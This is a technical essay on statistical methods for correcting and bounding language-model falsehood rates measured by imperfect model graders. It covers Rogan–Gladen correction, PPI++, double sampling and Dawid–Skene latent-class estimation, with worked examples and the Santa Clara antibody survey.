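Having a model grader check a hundred times as many claims, or estimating its sensitivity better, barely reduces the uncertainty in the corrected rate. Testing the grader on more known-true claims reduces it by improving the specificity estimate, until sampling error in the measured rate becomes the larger source of uncertainty.

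The correction replaces a systematic error with a random one, which can be larger. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Matthias Greiner showed in 2003 that a corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one. In the running example, the uncorrected rate is typically wrong by about 0.95 percentage points. With 500 known-true claims, the correction reduces this error to 0.52 points, but with only 100 it increases it to about 1.1 points. Setting negative estimates to zero would bring the error back down to about 0.7 points but introduce the upward bias already described. The correction also does harm when the uncorrected rate has little bias. At a true rate of 9.1%, for example, this checker's false positives and misses cancel, so the correction only adds noise.

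### Three ways to calculate an interval

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the example, it runs from −0.5% to 1.5%. It works badly when the calibration set contains only a few false positives, and it fails when there are none, because the second part of the variance is then zero, as if the evaluator knew that the checker's specificity was perfect.

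Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. It avoids the problem by adding a few imaginary observations:

1. Add about 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged claims to the test sample. Add one false positive and one correct pass to the known-true claims, and one catch and one miss to the known-false claims.
2. Recalculate p, f, Se, J and π from the enlarged counts.
3. Move the centre of the interval from the new π by 2 × 1.96² × [π Se(1 − Se)/m_F − (1 − π) f(1 − f)/m_T].
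4. Calculate the standard error from the variance formula with the new values, extend the interval 1.96 standard errors to either side, and cut it off at 0% and 100%.

If the checker caught 90 of the 100 known-false claims, the added observations raise the estimated false-positive rate, f, from 1% to 1.2% and lower the corrected rate to 0.31%. The final interval runs from zero to 1.4%. In simulations by Flor and colleagues, the intervals from this method and from a Bayesian one each contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

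A bootstrap is more flexible. The evaluator draws samples with replacement from the test claims, the known-true claims and the known-false claims, recalculates the corrected rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, and its upper end here is also about 1.4%. The evaluator can resample whole answers instead of single claims to allow for errors that occur together, or resample the same questions for two models to compare them fairly. But if the checker flagged none of the known-true claims, no resample will contain a flagged one either, so the bootstrap wrongly treats f as exactly zero.

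*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) uses the estimator with a bootstrap to find how many of 5,018,079 police reports of crashes in Texas mention a pregnancy. About one in a thousand do. A keyword search picked out 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. Human reviewers labelled a sample to estimate the model's error rates, which were close to zero. The final estimate, including reports that the keyword search had missed, was 5,467, with an interval from 5,306 to 5,577.

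They achieved this precision by correcting the model's errors within the group that the search had picked out, where most reports did mention a pregnancy. A false-positive rate of 0.1% would add at most a couple of reports in that group, but about 5,000 across all five million, nearly doubling the count. An evaluator of AI claims can use the same design if a quick first check picks out most of the falsehoods and someone also samples the remaining claims.

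The third approach is Bayesian. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, treat the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as three unknown numbers between 0 and 1, so the estimated rate cannot be negative. Three binomial distributions link these unknowns to the data, one for the flags in the test sample and one for each half of the calibration set. A computer finds which combinations of the three unknowns fit the data best. In the running example, a combination in which f is 2% would get little weight, because it would produce at least 200 flags among 10,000 claims and the checker produced 145. With uniform priors, which favour no value in advance, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from zero to a little over 1.1%.

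### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Gelman and Carpenter wrote their paper in response to a public dispute over a rate near zero. In early April 2020, Bendavid and colleagues at Stanford tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the coronavirus. Fifty tested positive, a raw rate of 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the volunteers and the county's population, the researchers reported that 2.5% to 4.2% of residents had been infected. That meant there were 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, and it implied that the virus killed 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected. Earlier estimates of this fatality rate, from areas with large outbreaks, were between 0.5% and 1%.

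The result depended on the specificity of the antibody test. The test had given two false positives in 401 blood samples known to be free of the antibodies, which suggests an f of 0.5%. With that f, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is 1.2%, before any adjustment for who volunteered. But an exact 95% interval for f runs from about 0.1% to 1.8%. If f were 1.5%, the test would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people who had never been infected. Gelman told The Stanford Daily that the true rate was obviously not zero but that the data were "consistent with zero".

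CHANCE's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* reports that critics soon found that the preprint's confidence intervals were wrong, apart from any doubts about the volunteers. Gelman and Carpenter's Bayesian interval for the unadjusted rate ran from 0% to 1.8%. The simple interval of 1.96 standard errors would have run from 0.2% to 2.1%, excluding zero, which shows how unreliable that method is when the specificity data contain only two false positives.

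The Stanford team then revised the preprint, adding specificity data that brought the total to 13 studies with 3,324 known-negative samples and 16 false positives. Pooled, these give a false-positive rate f of 0.48%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 0.8%, which would rule out all 50 positives being false. According to *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, the revised estimate was 1.2% before weighting, with an interval from 0.7% to 1.8%.

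Pooling is valid only if the false-positive rate was the same in every study. The separate counts, which Gelman and Vehtari (2022), in *Sensitivity and specificity in coronavirus testing*, reproduce with their code, make this hard to believe:

| Specificity studies | Known-negative samples | False positives | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with no false positives | 2,412 | 0 | 0% |
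| Six studies with at least one | 912 | 16 | 1.8% |
| All 13 pooled | 3,324 | 16 | 0.5% |

Sorting the studies by their results exaggerates the contrast, since some would have had no false positives by chance. But the statistician Will Fithian tested the counts and found them incompatible with a constant specificity. When he allowed specificity to vary between studies, he could no longer rule out an infection rate of zero in the survey. If conditions in the survey resembled those in the six studies, false positives could explain all 50 positive results.

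Gelman and Carpenter allowed for this with a hierarchical model, in which each study has its own specificity and sensitivity, drawn from a common distribution. The wider that distribution, the less one can infer from the 13 studies about the survey itself. With weak assumptions about the spread, the interval for the infection rate ran from 0% to 16%. The upper limit was high because only three studies had measured sensitivity, so the test might have caught only about one infection in ten. In that case, 16% of residents could have been infected even though only 1.5% tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter considered such a low sensitivity unrealistic. When they assumed that error rates vary only moderately between studies, the interval narrowed to 0.1% to 2.1%.

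The answer then depends on an assumption the researchers chose. Gelman and Carpenter argue that every analysis makes such a choice, and that pooling the studies amounts to assuming no variation between them. Their argument is convincing, but it doesn't make the assumption any easier to check. They concluded that the data were consistent both with the Stanford team's claims and with an infection rate near zero.

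### Applying the correction to model graders

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, brought the Rogan–Gladen estimator and the Lang–Reiczigel interval to model graders. Its formulas estimate a model's accuracy, so "positive" means correct and the symbols translate as follows:

| Symbol in the paper | Meaning | Equivalent here |
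|---|---|---|
| θ | Share of answers that are correct | 1 − π |
| p | Share of answers judged correct | 1 − p |
| q₁, "sensitivity" | Correct answers judged correct | Sp |
| q₀, "specificity" | Incorrect answers judged incorrect | Se |

The paper's estimator, θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1), gives the same result as the formula for π once sensitivity and specificity are swapped, and J is the same in both. But a reader who put the paper's "specificity" into the formula for a falsehood rate would subtract the share of missed falsehoods instead of the share of false positives.

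In the paper's simulations, a grader accepted 90% of correct answers and rejected 70% of incorrect ones. With 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected interval almost never did. The paper also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. The corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time, but were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. An interval that wide may be acceptable for a win rate near 50%, but it would be useless for a falsehood rate of 0.5%.

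*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also proposes dividing the calibration budget by labelling a small pilot set, then collecting more of whichever kind of claim, known-true or known-false, contributes most to the uncertainty. For the running example, its approximate rule gives about 21 known-true claims for each known-false one. The rule uses the measured rate in place of the true rate, which is inaccurate when most flags are false positives. Minimising the variance formula directly gives about 66 to one. By either ratio, nearly all the calibration claims should be known-true, whereas the hidden test claims in DeepFact were mostly false.

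The paper works out when using human labels to calibrate a grader and correct its results gives a more precise rate than estimating the rate directly from the same number of human-labelled, randomly chosen answers. Correction does best when the true rate is near 50%. At a true rate of 0.5%, the paper's formula implies that correction is more precise only if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are both above about 99.5%, even if the grader checks an unlimited number of answers.

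The running example falls well short of that. Its calibration set of 600 claims gives a standard error of 0.52 percentage points. If people correctly labelled 600 randomly chosen claims instead, they would find about three falsehoods, and the standard error would be 0.29 points. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference, another way to combine the two kinds of label, has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. It needs labelled output from the model under test.

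Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that one calibration set can, in principle, serve many models. The set's proportion of false claims doesn't have to match the new model's output, because sensitivity and specificity are each measured on only one kind of claim, true or false. The evaluator can therefore add extra falsehoods to the set, or keep using it as models improve. In a simulation where true accuracy was 50% and accuracy in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%, the Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed correct on average, while the other corrections the paper compared became biased.

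### Do error rates carry over?

That simulation held the grader's error rates fixed. In real use they may change with the model or the topic. Suppose that an evaluator measures Se and f on model B's claims and uses them to correct model A's rate. The corrected rate for A will then be wrong by

[ (1 − π)(f_A − f_B) + π(Se_A − Se_B) ] / J_B,

where π is A's true rate. When π is small, this is close to (f_A − f_B) / J_B. If the checker wrongly flags 1.5% of A's true claims and 1% of B's, A's corrected rate will be about half a percentage point too high, however large the calibration set.

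*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows how badly this can go in practice. Its case study compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The graders saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the right choice. The study imitated a common situation in which an evaluator has reference labels for an established model, here Qwen, and applies the grader error rates estimated from them to a new model.

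In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. But the grader, Mistral Large, had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, against 0.38 on Qwen's. Most of the difference in J came from false positives, which here are correct answers that the grader rejected. It rejected 25% of Gemma's correct answers and only 1% of Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
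|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with Qwen's error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The uncorrected comparison already favoured the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. When both corrections use the same f and Se, f cancels in the difference, leaving the measured difference divided by J. A shared correction can therefore never change which model comes out ahead. Separate calibration removed the false certainty, but J was so close to zero that the result was too imprecise to be useful.

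A second grader, Gemma 4 31B, also rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers and between 2% and 3% of Qwen's. This suggests that the rejections were due more to Gemma 3's answers than to one particular grader. Some of those answers may have reached the right choice through incomplete or faulty reasoning, which the graders were told to reject. A checker that looks up single factual claims is unlikely to have error rates this high, but when the falsehood rate is near zero, a much smaller difference in error rates between models would be enough to mislead.

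The paper recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a good reason not to use the same error rates across models, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that the rates are the same. In mathematics, for example, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction with Mistral Large still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

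This check is even weaker when the true rates are near zero. With 500 known-true claims from each model and a false-positive rate f of about 1%, the standard error of the difference between the two models' estimated false-positive rates is 0.6 percentage points. That is as large as the difference that reversed the ranking of two models with true rates of 0.2% and 0.8%.

### Why better models may be harder to check

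A checker's sensitivity, if measured on an older model's output, may be too high for a newer model. Developers tend to remove plain mistakes first, such as a wrong capital city, and checkers catch those most easily. The remaining errors are more likely to be subtle, such as a correct finding with the wrong qualification, so the same checker misses a larger share of them.

The true claims can change too. A more capable model may correctly answer harder questions that the older one got wrong or avoided, so more of its true claims may be difficult to verify. Careful checkers may also disagree about more of them, with a strict checker flagging more as false. This would raise the false-positive rate, though more careful wording could lower it.

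An invented example shows how the two changes combine. A checker catches every plain error and half the subtle ones. It flags a tenth of the true claims that are hard to verify and none of those that are easy to verify. Each model makes 10,000 claims.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain errors | 160 | 10 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 40 |
| True rate | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
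| Share of true claims that are hard to verify | 10% | 15% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Measured rate | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Rate corrected with the older model's error rates | 2.0% | 0.9% |

The correction is exact for the older model but gives the newer one nearly twice its true rate. The newer model's corrected rate would have been too low, at 0.33%, if only its errors had become subtler, and too high, at 1.06%, if only its true claims had become harder to verify. These effects partly offset each other, but the false positives have the larger effect because almost all the claims are true.

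Differences in topic cause the same difficulty, as VERISCORE's lower specificity on research reports than on biographies suggests. An evaluator can calculate the checker's error rates separately for each topic, or for short and long answers, correct the measured rate within each group and then combine the results. Each group then needs its own known-true claims, thousands of them if the rate of falsehood is low. A hierarchical model like Gelman and Carpenter's can reduce that number by sharing information across topics, but it needs enough topics to estimate how much their error rates vary. In the Santa Clara dispute, the 13 specificity studies were enough for a rough estimate of how much specificity varied between studies, but the three sensitivity studies were too few to estimate the variation in sensitivity.

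## Correcting a rate with a randomly rechecked sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction goes wrong when a checker's error rates on the calibration set differ from those on the claims under test. An evaluator can avoid this problem by measuring the errors on the tested claims themselves. A model grader labels every claim cheaply, a careful human checker relabels a random part of them, and the evaluator adjusts the grader's rate by the average difference between the two sets of labels:

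corrected rate = p − (false positives found − misses found) / n,

where p is the share of claims that the grader flagged and n is the number of rechecked claims.

In the example of 10,000 claims with 50 falsehoods, the grader flags 145, so p is 1.45%. Suppose the careful checker relabels 1,000 randomly chosen claims and finds ten false positives and one miss. The grader therefore flagged nine more claims in the sample than it should have, or 0.90%, and the corrected rate is 1.45% − 0.90% = 0.55%.

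The method works even if the grader makes more mistakes on some topics than others, because a random sample contains each topic in about the right proportion. It requires only that the evaluator choose the claims at random and that the careful labels be correct.

### Double sampling

Statisticians call this design double sampling, and Tenenbein published the theory for two-way classifications in 1970. *Estimating Change in a Proportion by Combining Measurements* (Swensen, 1988) applied it to employment in Norway. Government registers covered everyone but were sometimes out of date or used different definitions. A quarterly interview survey was more accurate but reached only a sample.

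Tenenbein's estimator treats the two groups that the cheap method creates separately. Applied to claims, it is

π = (share flagged) × (share of rechecked flagged claims that are false) + (share unflagged) × (share of rechecked unflagged claims that are false).

Its precision depends on K, the squared correlation between the cheap labels and the careful ones. If N is the total number of claims, the variance is approximately

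π(1 − π) × [(1 − K) / n + K / N].

The grader's labels would be useless if K were 0 and as good as careful labels if K were 1. In the running example, K is only 0.28, even though the grader labels about 99% of claims correctly. Most of the claims it flags are true, so a flag is weak evidence that a claim is false.

### Prediction-powered inference and the weight λ

Machine-learning researchers introduced the simple difference method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference (PPI). It can be less precise than ignoring the grader. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by giving the grader's labels an adjustable weight, λ:

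π = y + λ(p_rest − p_sample).

Here y is the share of rechecked claims that are false, p_sample is the share of rechecked claims that the grader flagged, and p_rest is the share of the other claims that it flagged. A λ of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a λ of 0 uses only the careful labels.

Suppose the evaluator rechecks 645 random claims. The grader had flagged 12 of them, when about nine would be expected, and four of those 12 are false. None of the unflagged claims is false. The careful labels alone give a rate of 4 / 645 = 0.62%. The grader flagged 1.86% of the sample but 1.42% of the rest, so the sample probably contains too many falsehoods. With λ = 1, the correction subtracts the full difference of 0.44 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 0.18%. This overcorrects because it treats every extra flag as an extra falsehood.

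When the evaluator rechecks only a small part of the claims, Chen and colleagues' formula for the best λ gives a value close to the share of flagged claims that are false minus the share of unflagged claims that are false. In the example, this is 31% − 0.05%, or about 0.31, and a small adjustment for the size of the recheck lowers it to 0.29. The corrected rate is then 0.49%.

In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the rechecked claims, and a dozen flags give only a rough value. A poor choice of λ makes the result less precise, but it biases the result only if λ depends on the same labels the evaluator is averaging. That bias disappears in large samples.

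For true-or-false labels, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise in large samples as the maximum-likelihood estimate. Tenenbein's 1970 estimator is the maximum-likelihood estimate for this design, so PPI++ is no more precise than it for a simple falsehood rate. But PPI++ also works for scores on a scale and for more complicated quantities, such as regression coefficients.

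### Sampling flagged and unflagged claims separately

A random recheck is inefficient when falsehoods are rare, because a random sample of 645 claims would include only about nine flagged ones. The evaluator can use the same 645 careful labels better by rechecking all 145 flagged claims and a random 500 of the 9,855 unflagged ones. Rechecking the flagged claims removes the false positives, and rechecking the unflagged sample gives an estimate of how many falsehoods the original labelling missed.

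Suppose that the checker confirms 45 flags and finds one false claim among the 500. The evaluator rechecked about one in 20 of the unflagged claims, so that one miss stands for about 20:

(45 + 1 × 9,855 / 500) / 10,000 = 64.7 / 10,000 ≈ 0.65%.

The model actually made 50 false claims, and the grader missed five of them. The table shows what the evaluator could find. The intervals cover only the uncertainty about false claims the grader missed.

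| Misses found among 500 | Chance of this result | Estimated rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 0.45% | 0.45% to 1.17% |
| 1 | 21% | 0.65% | 0.46% to 1.54% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.84% | 0.50% to 1.87% |

The estimates average 0.50%, the true rate, but none of the likely results is 0.50%. One claim moves the estimate by 0.2 percentage points, which is 40% of the true rate. The method is correct on average only because each miss found in the recheck counts as 20, so dismissing a single miss as a fluke would bias the estimates.

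Some unflagged claims could be false even if the recheck finds no misses. If 72 of them were false, a sample of 500 would contain none of the 72 about 2.5% of the time, so the upper limit remains at 1.17%. Only rechecking more unflagged claims would lower it much. With no misses among 2,000, the upper limit would be about 0.63%. At Niwa and colleagues' price of $7.50 per claim, that recheck would cost about $16,000, compared with $4,800 for the one that samples 500.

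### Why the usual intervals fail

Angelopoulos and colleagues use an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and they prove that this interval is valid as the number of labelled claims grows without limit. Here, though, the interval's reliability depends on the number of errors in the sample, which can be tiny even when the sample is large.

With one miss among 500, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.26% to 1.03%. The lower limit is impossible, because the checker has already confirmed 46 false claims, or 0.46%. With no misses, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single value 0.45%, which excludes the true rate. The sample contains no misses 77% of the time, so the 95% interval contains the true rate only 23% of the time. Bootstrapping has the same flaw.

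The intervals in the table use an exact method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. When a sample of 500 contains one miss, the upper limit is the miss rate at which such a sample would contain one miss or none only 2.5% of the time. That rate is 1.11% of unflagged claims, or about 109 claims. The lower limit is the rate at which the sample would contain one or more misses only 2.5% of the time. Exact intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time, but they are often wider than necessary.

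A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the share of misses and updates it with the sample. With no misses found, a uniform prior gives almost the same upper limit as the exact method, 1.17%. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives more weight to shares near zero and lowers the limit to about 0.94%. Neither prior is wrong, but the choice between them matters when the sample contains no misses. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) develops Bayesian versions of PPI, some of which also tune λ.

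In a third approach, Chen and colleagues calculate the interval on the log-odds scale, which keeps its limits between 0% and 100%. The method still requires a sensible standard error, which a sample containing no errors cannot provide.

### Which unflagged claims to recheck

The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty about misses by sampling more heavily where they are more likely. Dobi and colleagues do this at Pinterest, using risk scores from an existing safety model. Riskier and more widely viewed items have a higher chance of entering the daily sample, and each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of that chance. The score affects only an item's chance of being checked, not its label, so a poor score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Every item must have some chance of selection, or the estimate would miss violations among the excluded items.

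A grader's stated confidence could serve as the score for factual claims. Suppose the grader was unsure about 1,000 of the 9,855 unflagged claims, and those 1,000 contain four of the five misses. The table compares three ways of choosing the 500 claims to recheck.

| Unsure claims rechecked | Other claims rechecked | Weight of a miss in each group | Standard error from misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 51 | About 449 | 20 and 20 | 0.10 points |
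| 200 | 300 | 5 and 30 | 0.07 points |
| 400 | 100 | 2.5 and 89 | 0.10 points |

Moderate targeting reduces the error by about a third. Strong targeting undoes all of that reduction, because the one confident mistake is rarely found and counts as 89 falsehoods when it is. Dobi and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where precision fell sharply once the sampling relied too heavily on the risk score. Their system also warns analysts when a few heavily weighted items dominate an estimate.

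### Comparison with Rogan–Gladen

With 645 careful labels in the running example, the usual large-sample formulas give the following standard errors, which include the sampling error from testing only 10,000 claims.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on 645 random claims | 0.47 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | 0.42 points |
| Careful labels only (λ = 0) | 0.28 points |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.29) | 0.24 points |
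| All 145 flags and 500 unflagged claims | 0.12 points |

Both Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI give worse estimates than ignoring the grader. Ordinary PPI does so whenever the grader's errors outnumber the real falsehoods, as they do here, 105 to 50. Changing which claims the checker sees improves the estimate far more than changing the formula.

Chen and colleagues found that PPI++ has the largest advantage over Rogan–Gladen when the grader is weak, because Rogan–Gladen divides by Youden's J, which is small when the grader is weak. In their simulations, a grader with 60% sensitivity and specificity gave Rogan–Gladen intervals about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. But the simulated true rates ran from 10% to 90% and the best grader had a false-positive rate of 20%, so the simulations provide little evidence about how the intervals behave when a sample contains one error or none.

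They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a tenth of the votes as calibration labels. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 27 to 30 percentage points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ was clearly the best of the three, but the graders' labels added almost no precision. Each comparison had only 41 to 49 calibration votes, and the usual formula applied to those votes alone gives an interval about 24 to 26 points wide.

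*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that the best λ for PPI++ approaches zero as J does, so with a weak grader the estimate should fall back on the careful labels. Rogan–Gladen has no such fallback. In the paper's simulations of a five-point difference between two models, PPI++ intervals contained the true difference about 95% of the time at every level of grader quality, while Rogan–Gladen intervals based on shared error rates often missed it.

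On the biology questions where the shared Rogan–Gladen correction had put the wrong model ahead, PPI++ put the right one ahead. But it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 percentage points, when the true lead was 4.8, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value. The estimates were almost the same with either grader. With graders this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, so the most likely explanation for the error is that those questions happened to favour one model.

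Rogan–Gladen can still require less careful labelling, because PPI++ needs careful labels for each model's own output. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that PPI++ can't avoid this requirement by reusing labels. If the evaluator uses labels from one model to correct another, λ has to equal 1 / J to avoid bias. The PPI++ formula then becomes Rogan–Gladen, with the same assumption that the grader's error rates carry over from one model to the other.

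### How much labelling a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many careful labels a grader can replace. For any method that is correct on average and uses a random sample, the grader's labels can multiply the effective number of careful labels by at most

1 / (1 − K),

where K is again the squared correlation. In the running example the limit is 1.38, so 1,000 careful labels are worth at most 1,380, however many claims the grader checks.

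Their main theorem applies when the grader is right about a claim at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test. K is then at most one half, and the grader can at best double the value of the careful labels. The running example meets both conditions, because the grader labels 98.95% of claims correctly and the model is right in 99.5% of them.

This limit applies to almost any grader when the model's true rate is near zero. Here, a grader would have to make fewer than 50 errors in 10,000 claims to avoid it. The limit rises as the grader improves, so a grader with a tenth as many errors as the model could in theory make the labels up to 20 times as valuable.

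High agreement with careful labels does not guarantee that a grader will reduce the number of careful labels needed. If 0.5% of claims are false and a grader flags 0.5% at random, it agrees with the careful labels on 99% of claims and its measured rate is right on average, but its labels contain no information about which claims are false. Dorner and colleagues prove that useless graders can exist at any level of agreement from 50% to just below 100%.

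In their experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of 2024 graded a much weaker one. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers, the gain was always below two. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

The theorem doesn't apply when the grader is more reliable than the model it checks. This can happen if checking is easier than answering, as when the model answers from memory and the grader can look up the source. The theorem also assumes that every claim is equally likely to be rechecked. Rechecking all the flagged claims breaks that assumption, and the 645 labels then give the same precision as about 3,470 careful labels on random claims, more than five times as many. Dorner and colleagues found smaller gains when they combined PPI with separate sampling of groups, but errors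 were much more common on their benchmarks.

### Showing that a rate is below a limit

A developer may need to show only that a model's rate is below some limit, such as 1%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this that uses an imperfect grader:

1. Estimate the grader's sensitivity and false-positive rate from a small set of outputs with human labels.
2. Convert the limit for the true rate into the measured rate that the grader would report at that limit.
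3. Lower this figure by a margin for the uncertainty in both the error rates and the measured rate.
4. Certify the model if its measured rate is below the result.

In the running example, a true rate at the 1% limit corresponds to a measured rate of 1.89%. With 600 random human labels, the margin for a 95% test is about 0.76 percentage points, so the measured rate would have to be below 1.13% to pass. The model's measured rate is 1.45%, so the test fails to certify it even though its true rate is half the limit. The developer would need about 2,100 human labels for an even chance of certifying the model with this test, but only about 1,070 using human labels alone. Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which their test is more powerful than human labels alone, and this grader does not meet it.

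Feng and colleagues describe their protection against certifying an unsafe model as a finite-sample guarantee, but their theorem allows the error probability to exceed 5% by terms that shrink to zero only as the calibration set grows. One of these terms depends on the number of false claims in that set, and 600 random claims would contain only about three false ones. They acknowledge that the approximation may be inaccurate when failures are rare, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds for such cases. Their main simulation used a limit of 25%.

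Rechecking flagged and unflagged claims separately makes an exact test possible. If the checker confirms 45 of the 145 flags and finds no false claims in a random sample of 536 unflagged ones, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of these 10,000 claims are false. If the whole set contains five unflagged false claims, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 76%. The recheck takes 681 careful labels. The developer has to fix the sample size in advance, because adding claims until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

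*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate and lets them differ between groups of outputs. Feng and colleagues likewise report that setting plausible bounds on the error rates makes their test more precise. Such bounds can make up for a shortage of labels only if the evaluator has good evidence for the bounds.

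### Mistakes by the careful checker

All these methods treat the careful checker's labels as correct. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues point out that double sampling needs an infallible classifier, which may not exist or may cost too much. When falsehoods are rare, the weighting makes the careful checker's errors more damaging. If the checker wrongly rejects 0.2% of true claims, it will mark one true claim as false, on average, among the 500 unflagged claims. The weighting counts that error as 20 falsehoods, which raises the average estimate from 0.50% to about 0.70%.

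Contested claims have the same effect, since a strict checker may count one as a miss. The evaluator can reduce this effect with little extra work by having other experts examine every apparent miss, because there will usually be only one or two. This review can remove claims wrongly counted as misses, but it can't find a real miss that the careful checker also overlooked.

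## Estimating error rates when no label can be fully trusted

A rate corrected by calibration or rechecking inherits any errors in the labels the evaluator treats as correct. Walter and Irwig warned medical researchers in 1988 against assuming that one observer, such as a senior clinician, is always right, because this biases the error rates estimated for everyone else. The bias can be very large when few claims are false.

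### A perfect grader tested against faulty labels

Suppose an evaluator tests an error-free grader on 10,000 claims, 50 of which are false. The human reviewers who supplied the reference labels correctly marked all 50 as false, but they also marked 1% of the true claims as false.

| | Reference label "false" | Reference label "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Grader marks false | 50 | 0 |
| Grader marks true | 100 | 9,850 |

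The grader caught all 50 real falsehoods among the 150 "known false" claims. The other 100 are true but count as misses, so its sensitivity appears to be 33%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would then change its measured rate of 0.50%, which was exactly right, to 0.50% / 0.33, or 1.5%. The human checkers alone would have reported the same rate. A correction based on rechecking a random sample would give the same wrong figure.

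A perfect grader's apparent sensitivity equals the precision of the reference labels, so it falls as falsehoods become rarer. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same problem in radiology, where language models extract reference labels from doctors' reports. When 10% of patients were ill and the labels had 90% specificity, a perfect diagnostic system appeared to detect about 53% of cases. If 0.5% of patients were ill, the same labels would make it appear to detect 5%.

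Labelling errors distort estimates of specificity much less. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, describe an earlier suggestion by Greenberg and Jekel to measure a new test's false positives in a population where the disease is rare. Nearly everyone there is healthy, so an imperfect standard puts few ill people in the healthy group. Ordinary output from an accurate language model suits this method because most of its claims are true, provided the grader and the human checkers make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same true claims, those claims drop out of the "known true" group, and the grader's false-positive rate looks too low.

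### Inferring the truth from several checkers

Latent-class models treat the truth of each claim as unknown and estimate it together with every checker's error rates, so no checker has to serve as the standard. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). They wanted to measure errors in patient records when nobody knew the patient's true answer.

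Suppose that checkers A, B and C label 1,000 claims. The algorithm needs only the number of claims with each combination of flags:

1. Start with a guess about which claims are false, such as the majority vote. Here at least two checkers flag 215 claims, so the first estimate of the true rate is 21.5%.
2. Treat that guess as correct and calculate each checker's error rates. A flags 184 of the 215 supposed falsehoods (86%) and 36 of the other 785 claims (4.6%).
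3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that a claim with each combination of flags is false.
4. Recalculate the true rate and the error rates from the probabilities, so that a claim with an 18% probability counts as 0.18 of a falsehood. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

For a claim that only A flags, step 3 compares two products:

false: π × Se_A × (1 − Se_B) × (1 − Se_C) = 0.0056

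true: (1 − π) × f_A × (1 − f_B) × (1 − f_C) = 0.0258

The probability that the claim is false is 0.0056 / (0.0056 + 0.0258), or 18%.

| Who flags the claim | Claims | Probability false, first round | Probability false, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 109 | 99% | 99% |
| A and B | 39 | 93% | 92% |
| A and C | 36 | 77% | 75% |
| B and C | 31 | 62% | 39% |
| Only A | 36 | 18% | 25% |
| Only B | 61 | 9% | 7% |
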